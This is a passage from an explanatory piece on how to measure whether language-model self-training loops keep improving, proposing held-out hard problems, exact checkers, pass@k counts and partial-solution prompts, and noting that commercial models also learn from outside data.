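The two loops are identical for two rounds and still close after three, which is as long as many self-training experiments last. They would be even harder to tell apart by accuracy, which can keep rising as the model becomes more reliable on problems it has already solved.

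A better test would set aside problems that the starting model fails to solve in, say, 10,000 attempts each, and use an exact checker that also rules out lucky guesses. After every round, researchers would count how many of these problems the new model solves with the same number of attempts. Even slow growth in the count would show that progress is continuing. If the count stops growing, they should raise the training budget tenfold. The count would then rise again if the loop had been limited by search, but not if it had reached a true ceiling.

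Qu proposes giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and recording how often it finishes the rest. This could show progress before the model produces any complete solution of its own. If the model needs fewer steps in later rounds, it is getting closer to solving the problem alone. If it needs the same number in every round, more training of the same kind is less likely to help.

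None of the loops described here has been tested this way. Li, Huang and colleagues ran enough rounds but measured accuracy rather than pass@k. Liang and colleagues measured pass@k up to 1,024 but relied on outside problems and answers. To find out which inputs a loop needs, researchers would also have to remove them one at a time while keeping the amount of training fixed.

Progress at AI companies does not settle the question, because their models do not improve through their own outputs alone. Even Olmo 3 Think learned from two other models' reasoning traces, and the Instruct version added answers from several OpenAI models. Between releases, a company can also train a larger model, buy new problems or give the model better tools. Any of these changes could explain why a new model solves problems that the old one could not.
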